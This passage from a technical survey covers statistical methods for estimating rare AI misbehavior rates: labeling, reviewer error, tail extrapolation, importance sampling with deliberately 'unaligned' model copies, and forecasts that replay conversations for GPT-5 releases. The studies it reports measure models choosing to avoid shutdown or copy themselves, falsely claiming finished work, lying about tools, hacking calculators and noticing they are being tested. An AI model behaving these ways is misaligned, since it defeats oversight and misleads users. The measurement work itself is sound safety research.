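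Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) learns a smooth rule for turning uncertainty scores into chances of selection. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) updates the model as labels arrive. This usually beat an earlier sequential method on eight datasets, although simpler methods such as uniform sampling sometimes did better. For language models, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forms strata by how much other models' answers vary in meaning. It saved an average of 22.9% of the budget compared with uniform sampling.

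At one in a million, choosing carefully which interactions to label reduces the number of labels needed by far more than 23%, but that number is still too large. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the month's count with a standard error of ten events. A simple random sample would need 50 million interactions. If people instead read every flagged interaction, they would need only about 9 million unflagged ones. Nearly all of that work is due to the ten events the classifier missed. If it had missed only one, about 1 million unflagged interactions would be enough. A developer with money to spend will therefore usually gain more from a classifier that misses fewer events than from a better way of choosing which interactions to label.

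*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) studies events this rare in tasks such as finding records that refer to the same person, where there may be one match for every million or more non-matches. Its method starts from a model of which items are likely to match and adjusts the sampling as labels come in. In experiments, it had a lower average error than earlier methods with the same number of labels. It can help a developer whose classifier gives nearly all the rare events a high score, but a rare event with a low score will still have a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight if selected.

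### Mistakes by reviewers

Everything so far has assumed that reviewers label correctly, but people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers missed 30% of the 81 events that pass both classifiers, they would confirm about 57.

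*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

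These experiments used pictures, and most had targets in 2–5% of trials. The 14% precision after two classifiers is within the range of rates the analysis covered. The 0.09% precision after one classifier is far below that range, and a reviewer reading those flags would see an event about once every two working days. A second classifier may therefore improve reviewers' accuracy as well as save them time.

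People can also err in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As examples of one category became rarer, they stretched it to include more borderline items. Reviewing a transcript involves both searching a long text and judging borderline claims, so either bias is plausible. Rereading a fixed set of labeled cases every month would show whether reviewers' standard is drifting.

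Reviewers' false alarms do the most harm among the unflagged interactions. Suppose people read 10,000 unflagged interactions and wrongly label one as an event. That event has a weight of about 10,000, so the developer would report roughly 10,000 missed events instead of ten. Several people should check any event with a large weight before it enters the estimate. At Pinterest, specialists review the items that most affect the result when the measured rate jumps.

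Having more people read each case improves accuracy but takes more work. Dobi and colleagues compared ordinary reviewers with specialists' labels in two policy areas. Taking the majority of three reviewers instead of one raised sensitivity by about three percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate by one to two. Using three reviewers for each of the 581 cases would take 1,743 readings. Having two people read each case and sending only their disagreements to a specialist would take fewer. If each reader recognizes 80% of the events and their misses are independent, at least one will recognize 96%, or about 78 of the 81. The real gain is smaller because both readers tend to miss the same subtle events.

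Planted cases can keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance. Airport security systems add fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners when they have spotted one. Screeners who perform poorly get more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known target, followed by feedback, helped students find more targets in the ordinary trials without a significant rise in false alarms.

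In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind. So a reviewer who sees many planted cases of invented test results may get no better at noticing deleted files. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement less to the feedback than to people expecting more targets. The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

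### Conversations that reviewers may not read

Privacy rules can prevent reviewers from reading part of the traffic. Weighting cannot correct for this, because those interactions have no chance of being selected. Suppose reviewers may read 70 million of the month's 100 million interactions, and the developer estimates 70 events among them. Scaling up to 100 events assumes that the behavior is equally common in the other 30 million. If those are business coding sessions with ten times the rate, they contain 300 events, and the true total is 370. The rates from Williams and colleagues have the same limitation, because their study left out business customers.

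A developer may be able to run a classifier on conversations that reviewers can't read. This gives a count of flags, but no one can check how many are false. The developer then has to use the precision measured on readable traffic, but precision changes with the base rate, which is unknown for the unreadable conversations.

Giving reviewers only part of a session also causes errors. Software that removes names and addresses may also remove the evidence that a file went to the wrong person. Showing reviewers only the flagged response keeps the rest of the conversation private, but they may miss that the user authorized the action 20 turns earlier. The developer can estimate the effect of partial access by using sessions whose users have agreed to full review, with one group of reviewers reading the complete text and another reading the partial version.

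This is less of a problem for Pinterest's reviewers, who label posted content without seeing users' identities. The company also limits who can open the samples and how long it keeps them. The contents of a private conversation can identify its author even after the account name is removed, so a developer that wants to limit how much sensitive material reviewers see has another reason to send them 581 cases instead of 100,090.

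## Estimating rates too low to observe before release

Before release, a developer has no traffic from the new model to review, and measuring a rate of one in a million to within about 10% by direct testing takes around 100 million answers. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates from thousands of answers instead. Some extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test, while others sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often and then correct for the alteration. Both approaches use probabilities that a pass-or-fail test does not record.

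### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

If a model answers 1,000 prompts without an event, a pass-or-fail test treats all of them as equally safe. But their elicitation probabilities may range from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities and use the highest ones to forecast three risks in a much larger set of *n* prompts:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* prompts.
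- *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one event when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

These measures can differ widely. If each of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst-query risk is 0.1% and the behavior frequency at a 50% threshold is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

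To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

The score rises with the probability and can be any real number. It is about −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.93 for one in a thousand and 0.37 for one half.

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

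ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a *Gumbel distribution*, whose upper tail has this form. Nothing guarantees that a model's scores will behave this way, so developers have to check the line against data.

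Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. By definition *S* is 1/*n* at that score, so

−ln *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*,

and therefore

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The corresponding elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−*Q*(*n*))), which is the forecast of worst-query risk.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the tenth-riskiest has one of one in a million, with the other eight scores on the line between them. The fit gives *a* ≈ −3.32 and *b* ≈ −13.33, and the forecasts are:

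| Prompts | Score exceeded by one prompt in this many | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.24 | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | −0.55 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 42% |

The paper's formula for *Q*(*n*) contains ln *n* − *b*, which is almost certainly a misprint for ln *n* + *b*. The minus sign contradicts the line before the formula. In this example, it would also give 99.8% for the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts already tested, when the measured value was 0.1%.

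A developer who wants the base rate needs the average elicitation probability over all prompts. If the line in the example continued to the highest probabilities, this average would be about 15 in a million, or 1,500 events in a month of 100 million interactions. About 95% of those events would come from the riskiest one in 1,000 prompts, and the test contains only one such prompt. Averaging over the tested prompts alone would give an estimate of about 130 events.

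### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others and compared the forecast with the actual maximum. In most experiments, the event was the tested model producing one particular sentence containing harmful information, because they could calculate its probability without generating any answers.

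In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action (seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere). The prompts were 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

The researchers compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast. An error of one order of magnitude means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

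| Forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Harmful sentence, aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Harmful keyword, behavior frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Misaligned choice, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| The same, where no tested prompt exceeded 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
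| Misaligned choice, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Some of these large errors may not matter, because the probability that a model outputs one exact sentence can be so small that a forecast a thousand times too high is still close to zero.

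The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it usually erred on the safe side. In a related experiment on choosing which model should write test prompts, the overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further beyond the test.

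The results on misaligned choices look much better, but those questions were easier to forecast. If a tested prompt already makes the model choose the bad option most of the time, the maximum probability of that choice has little room to rise. The fairer test uses only cases where no tested prompt had exceeded 50%, and the advantage over the baseline is smaller there. For random groups of ten questions, the two methods had similar errors. The forecasts of behavior frequency were off by a factor of about 11 on average, so if the forecast is 100 affected prompts, the true number could easily be 9 or 1,100. Jones and colleagues also caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it is free to act.

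A single sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general, because a model can give the same information in many ways. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment to address this, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, with 100 answers per prompt, the lowest elicitation probability the experiment can distinguish from zero is 1%, so the result is evidence about fairly common failures.

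### Sensitivity to the test set

Because the forecast depends on ten prompts, one unusual prompt can change it a lot. If the riskiest prompt in the example had an elicitation probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would rise from 18% to 54%. If that prompt had only matched the second riskiest, at 0.02%, the forecast would fall to 9%. In the experiments on behavior frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random tests roughly halved the error. A developer with one test can't do this, but can at least refit the line to random resamples of the prompts to see how unstable the forecast is.

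A larger danger is that the test may miss an entire kind of prompt that triggers the behavior. If one request in 100,000 is of a kind that triggers it 10% of the time, these requests alone produce a base rate of one in a million. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of including none of them, and its ten highest scores then don't reflect them. The line can forecast the tail only if the tail continues the pattern seen in the test.

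The method also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because the same model wrote both sets and only the number of prompts changed. It may not hold after release, since users find new uses for a model and attackers adjust their prompts to whatever works. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage and updating the forecasts with real traffic after release, which would gradually correct for such changes.

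Their largest deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to the running example's 100 million interactions would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, and nobody has checked a forecast that relies on that large an extrapolation.

### Sampling from an altered model

Extrapolation requires elicitation probabilities, which are themselves hard to measure when they are low. *Importance sampling* reduces the work by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that produces the event more often. Each answer then gets a weight:

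weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered model.

The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of all answers that contain the event, divided by the total number of answers. If the altered model is 100,000 times as likely as the original to produce an answer containing the event, that answer counts as one hundred-thousandth of an event. The method suits language models because they assign a probability to every *token*, or word fragment, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate the weights exactly.

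Suppose the event has a true probability of one in a million for some prompt, and the altered model produces it 10% of the time. Among 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 100 will contain the event. If the alteration made every such answer more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.1, or one in 100,000. The estimate is then 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true probability.

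Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give an error formula that can be written as

relative error = √((1 − *r* + *v*) ÷ (*rN*)),

where *N* is the number of answers, *r* is the share that contain the event under the altered model, and *v* measures how unevenly the weights vary among those answers (their variance divided by the square of their mean). With equal weights, *v* is zero and the relative error is √(0.9 ÷ 100), or 9.5%. The original model would need about 110 million answers to reach the same precision. If *v* is 10, the error from 1,000 answers rises to 33%.

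Importance sampling makes false positives much easier to handle, though it doesn't eliminate them. The classifier from the earlier examples would flag about 90 of the 100 events and about one of the 900 harmless answers. Harmless answers have an average weight of about 1.1, so a single typical false flag would add roughly 1,100 in a million to the estimate when the true rate is one in a million. But a person can read all 91 flagged answers in an hour or two and remove the false one, whereas the same classifier would produce 100,000 false flags in a month of ordinary traffic.

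### Events that the altered model rarely produces

Weighting gives the correct rate on average for any altered model that can produce every answer the original can. But a single estimate may be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the event in the way the original usually does.

Suppose the event is a false report that a job succeeded. Of the original model's false reports, 20% invent a test result and 80% leave out an error message. The altered model invents test results in 10% of its answers but leaves out error messages in only one in a million. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model will contain about 100 invented results, all with similar weights, and almost certainly no omissions. The estimate will be 0.2 in a million, with an apparent error of about 10%. In the running example, a developer would expect around 20 events a month when the true number is 100.

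About one sample in 1,000 includes an omission. Its weight is 0.8, which raises the estimate to about 800 in a million, or 80,000 events a month. These rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is right on average even though almost every individual estimate is wrong. The true relative error is about 2,500%, but it cannot be detected from the answers in a typical sample.

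Yang and colleagues emphasize that the weights in a sample cannot show whether the altered model covers ways of producing the event that are absent from the sample. A developer can build several altered models by different methods and compare their estimates. If the estimates disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one model is missing some of the ways the event can occur. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models cover them all, since models built from the same examples of misbehavior may share the same gaps.

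A result of zero is also easy to misread. Angell and colleagues report a 0.0 probability that Qwen2.5-7B answers a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 14% probability for a paraphrase of the same request. The zero means only that the altered model's sample contained no answer that counted as harmful. The rule of three can't provide an upper limit here, because a harmful answer missing from the sample could have had a large weight.

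### What researchers have tested

The earliest of these studies, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), uses importance sampling on the inputs to estimate how often a random input makes one particular token the model's most likely next token. The model's response to each input is fixed, so all the randomness comes from the choice of input. Later studies examine whole answers, and most hold the prompt fixed.

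Angell and colleagues altered five open models to refuse less often. They drew 1,000 answers to each harmful request from each altered model and used importance sampling to estimate how the original would behave. These estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 of the original's answers, and importance sampling reached a given accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling the original directly. For instance, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. In tests of flattery and invented facts on two of the models, the method helped more when the behavior was rarer.

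But 10,000 answers can't verify a probability much below one in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests to which the original model had given no harmful answer. The same paper reports a probability of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. No direct sample could confirm this figure, so it depends entirely on the altered model covering the main ways Phi-4 would give a harmful answer.

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could check. In one type of event, a particular word appeared anywhere in a short text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to that word coming next, even if it then picks another. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives an accurate reference value for the event's probability from ordinary samples, most of which never contain the word. For the rarest events, this reference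 value had a relative standard error of about 1%.

Their method, *iterative unalignment*, repeatedly adjusts a copy of the model to make the event more likely, while penalizing large departures from the original. It can start without examples of the event, but it needs a signal that points toward the event, such as the probability of the chosen word. The signal can also favor some harmless outputs, which only wastes samples, but it must cover every important way the event can happen.

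The researchers tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while ordinary sampling would have needed 92 million. Even including the training of the altered model, the total computation was more than 800 times lower. But for events that occurred in more than one text in 10,000, the training usually took more computation than it saved.

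With only 128 samples, 95% of estimates for word events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate. If the same accuracy held in the running example, a true rate of 100 events a month could give an estimate anywhere from 7 to 1,500. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a risk is negligible, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the old one.

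The method worked less well on Gemma-2 than on the smaller model, and less well on events that required three words in any order. Both results suggest that it could work poorly on a large commercial model's deception, which can take many more forms. Researchers would also have no exact reference value to check the estimate against.

Dorman and colleagues estimate these probabilities without building an altered model. Their procedure starts with a complete text, cuts it at a random point, has the original model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version based on its score. It favors extreme scores to different degrees, then corrects for this preference to estimate how often the original model produces such scores in ordinary sampling. On the story-writing model, it could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with a similar number of generated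 tokens. Doubling the run length still substantially changed some of the most extreme estimates, so these are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The samples can also show what a failure looks like. Some of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned these texts surprisingly high probabilities. But the procedure needs a score that rises gradually as a text approaches the event, such as a readability index. An event like "the agent deleted the wrong folder" either happens or doesn't, so it doesn't provide one. When Yang and colleagues tried the procedure on their word events, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the compute of their own method. They chose the events and gave their own method a well-matched signal, so an independent comparison might show a smaller gap.

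Outsiders usually can't alter a commercial model or see its token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's responses. It generates prompts from random numbers, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, creates variations of them and repeats. If it keeps the top 10% in each of five rounds, and 10% of the final set reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million. With 1,000 prompts in each set, this takes about 6,000 responses.

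Eshra and colleagues applied RareTrap to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for extremely long responses and, in the open models, endless repetition, both of which are easy to score by degree. RareTrap builds its prompts from tokens it selects using another model's numerical map of its vocabulary, and the prompts need not resemble what users write. Using a different map can produce a very different probability of the behavior for the same model. The researchers therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behavior is in deployment.

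| Work | What varies | Access required | Events tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Artificial inputs | Model internals | One particular next token |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts written by a model | Token probabilities or many repeated answers | Harmful information, misaligned choices |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Model internals | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts |
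| Dorman and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Generated text, plus token probabilities for some scores | Readability, probability of the text |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Model internals | Words, word combinations, a profanity score |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Responses only | Very long or repetitive responses |

### From a fixed prompt to a deployment rate

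Precise estimates for a few prompts can still give the wrong base rate, because the base rate is an average over all the requests users send. In the earlier case, one request in 100,000 triggers the behavior 10% of the time. Suppose every other request has an elicitation probability of one in a billion. A developer who measures 100 random prompts perfectly will almost certainly find one in a billion for each and predict 0.1 events a month, when the true number is about 100. Importance sampling solves the problem of rare answers here, but not that of rare requests. As the large differences between paraphrases showed, a prompt's wording alone can move it between the high-probability and low-probability groups.

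Covering 10,000 prompts at 1,000 answers each takes 10 million answers. Iterative unalignment needs 38,400 training samples for a single prompt and event, so training a separate altered model for each of 10,000 prompts would take 384 million samples, nearly four months of the running example's traffic. Angell and colleagues use one altered model for all the requests in a dataset, which takes much less computation but may work poorly for some requests. A developer who needs only the average across prompts can also draw one or a few answers for each of many prompts instead of measuring every prompt precisely.

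Angell and colleagues did forecast risk on new prompts. They estimated elicitation probabilities for 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases described earlier and used them to predict the worst-case risk among the rest. If a share *F* of prompts have elicitation probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. The predictions were close to the actual results. But the split was random, so most requests probably had paraphrases in both groups, and the new prompts were far more like the measured ones than real users' prompts would be. Angell and colleagues suggest a realistic distribution of harmless prompts as valuable future work, and real conversations are an obvious source.

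### Long agent sessions

An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences between the two models accumulate. Suppose the ratio at each token typically differs from one by about 10% in either direction, and these differences are independent. The weights then become more uneven as the text gets longer, and the developer needs more answers containing the event to match the precision of 100 equally weighted ones:

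| Length in tokens | Events needed in the sample |
|---|---|
| 10 | 111 |
| 50 | 165 |
| 100 | 272 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 million |

At 1,000 tokens, a few answers with huge weights determine the estimate, and most samples contain none of them. Agent sessions can be far longer, especially if the model reasons in writing before each step. Yang and colleagues found that their method stayed efficient as texts grew from 10 to 50 tokens, which suggests that careful training can keep the ratios from becoming too extreme. However, those texts were still much shorter than the output of an afternoon of coding.

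Sessions also contain text that the model didn't write. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user and multiplying the weights of the model's turns, though they haven't tested this. The user's turns need no weights if the simulated user responds to both models the same way. An agent's tools would need similar treatment. The estimate would describe real deployment only if the simulated users and tools behave like real ones.

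One remedy is to alter less of the session. In Angell and colleagues' method, the altered model can write just the opening of an answer, and the original model then finishes it. Tokens from the original model have a ratio of exactly one, so they add no instability. A developer could also let the original model run an agent session until a job fails, and use the altered model only for the report that follows. In the running example, one interaction in 100 involves a failed job, and the model misreports one failed job in 10,000. The developer can measure the first rate directly and would need importance sampling only for the second, which is within the range that Angell and colleagues could check against ordinary sampling. This works if the cause of the false report lies in the report itself. If the agent made the decisive mistake 20 steps earlier, altering only the report may miss how the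 false report usually arises.

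## Predicting production rates by replaying real conversations

A developer can get a realistic mix of prompts by reusing people's conversations with its previous model. In *deployment simulation*, the developer cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next response. The share of these responses that contain a behavior is the forecast of the behavior's base rate after release. Williams and colleagues tested the method on four OpenAI releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and compared the forecasts with production traffic.

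### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent production traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each behavior, and calculate the rates.
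5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real traffic and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Each replay covers a single response, so the new model continues a conversation that the old model helped to write. If the new model tends to make a mistake in its first answer and hide it in its fifth, the replay won't show this. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

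About 700,000 of the study's 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of the three earlier models. Eleven of the 20 behaviors were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production rates, but the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

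The researchers compared replay with two simpler forecasts. The first was that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The second came from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covered nine of the 11 kinds of forbidden content.

### How close the forecasts came

For those nine kinds of content, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the test with challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the test's six errors were on extremist content, where neither the old model nor the new one failed any of the prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. In the ten cases where both methods predicted a direction, replay was right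 nine times and the test seven times. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the test nine times, little better than guessing.

Across all 20 behaviors and three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation is high partly because some behaviors are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. The median error was about a factor of 1.5 for both.

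The rates for GPT-5.4 are per 100,000 responses, with the largest forecast errors first:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
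| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
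| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Help with nonviolent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
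| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |

All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more dangerous error when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was far below GPT-5.2's rate, but the behavior became three times as common. Chance can't explain this miss, because if OpenAI replayed about 200,000 conversations, it found only about three cases, when the true rate would have produced about 70.

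Replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change that much, so they can't use replay only for those behaviors.

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If *r* is the observed rate of a rare behavior and *x* is the forecast divided by *r*, the penalty for an imperfect forecast is approximately

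*r*(*x* − 1 − ln *x*).

Replay scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average, so the study doesn't show that replay is better. The average depends mostly on the most common behaviors, because the same proportional error counts 100 times as much for a behavior that is 100 times as common. Replay scored much worse on fabricated facts, which nearly canceled its much better score on lying about tools. A behavior that occurs once in a million responses would barely affect the average, even if its forecast were terrible.

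### The amended preregistration

Researchers *preregister* a study by recording their predictions and tests before they see the results, so that they can't adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when people had been using the model for about six weeks. They kept the same tests and list of behaviors, and nobody on the team looked at the production rates until the next day.

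After seeing the rates, the team found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts from the challenging prompts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The results at each stage were:

| Forecasts | Replay against no change | Replay against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
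| March 6, before release | Better on 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | Better on 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing the rates | Better on 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better on 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing the rates | Better on 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better on 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

Here *p* is the probability of an average score at least this favorable to replay if neither method were better. In the final comparison with the challenging prompts, *p* is just below the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmatory. A confirmatory test has to be fixed before anyone knows the outcome, because researchers may otherwise check disappointing numbers more carefully than pleasing ones. Both corrections made replay look worse, so there is no sign of favoritism. But the result is fragile because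 it depends on nine behaviors, and related ones such as hate and harassment may rise and fall together. For the March forecasts, the only ones made before release, *p* was above 0.05 in both comparisons.

### Unfaithful replays and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay conditions differ from production, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations after release. Any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the replay conditions or from chance. Comparing it with the original replay, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, shows the effect of the older conversations. The two errors multiply:

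forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on old conversations ÷ replay on new ones) × (replay on new conversations ÷ real rate).

These two errors can also cancel out. If the old conversations double the estimated rate and the replay conditions halve it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

For GPT-5.4, the replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so they account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the responses with different software from that used in production, which they say they have since fixed. They also suggest using the most recent conversations, because rates varied from week to week even under the same model.

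The small effect of changed conversations is encouraging, because engineers can fix software but can't control what users ask. However, the evidence comes from successive versions of the same chatbot, and Williams and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how well replay would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a new version could send email for the first time, the old conversations would contain few requests that tested this ability.

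### Whether a replay looks like a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues checked for this in GPT-5.2 using production conversations, replays of those conversations, and six groups of standard tests, which included coding tasks, competition mathematics and scenarios designed to elicit deception.

| Measure | Production | Replay | Standard tests |
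|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to GPT-5.2 classify the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

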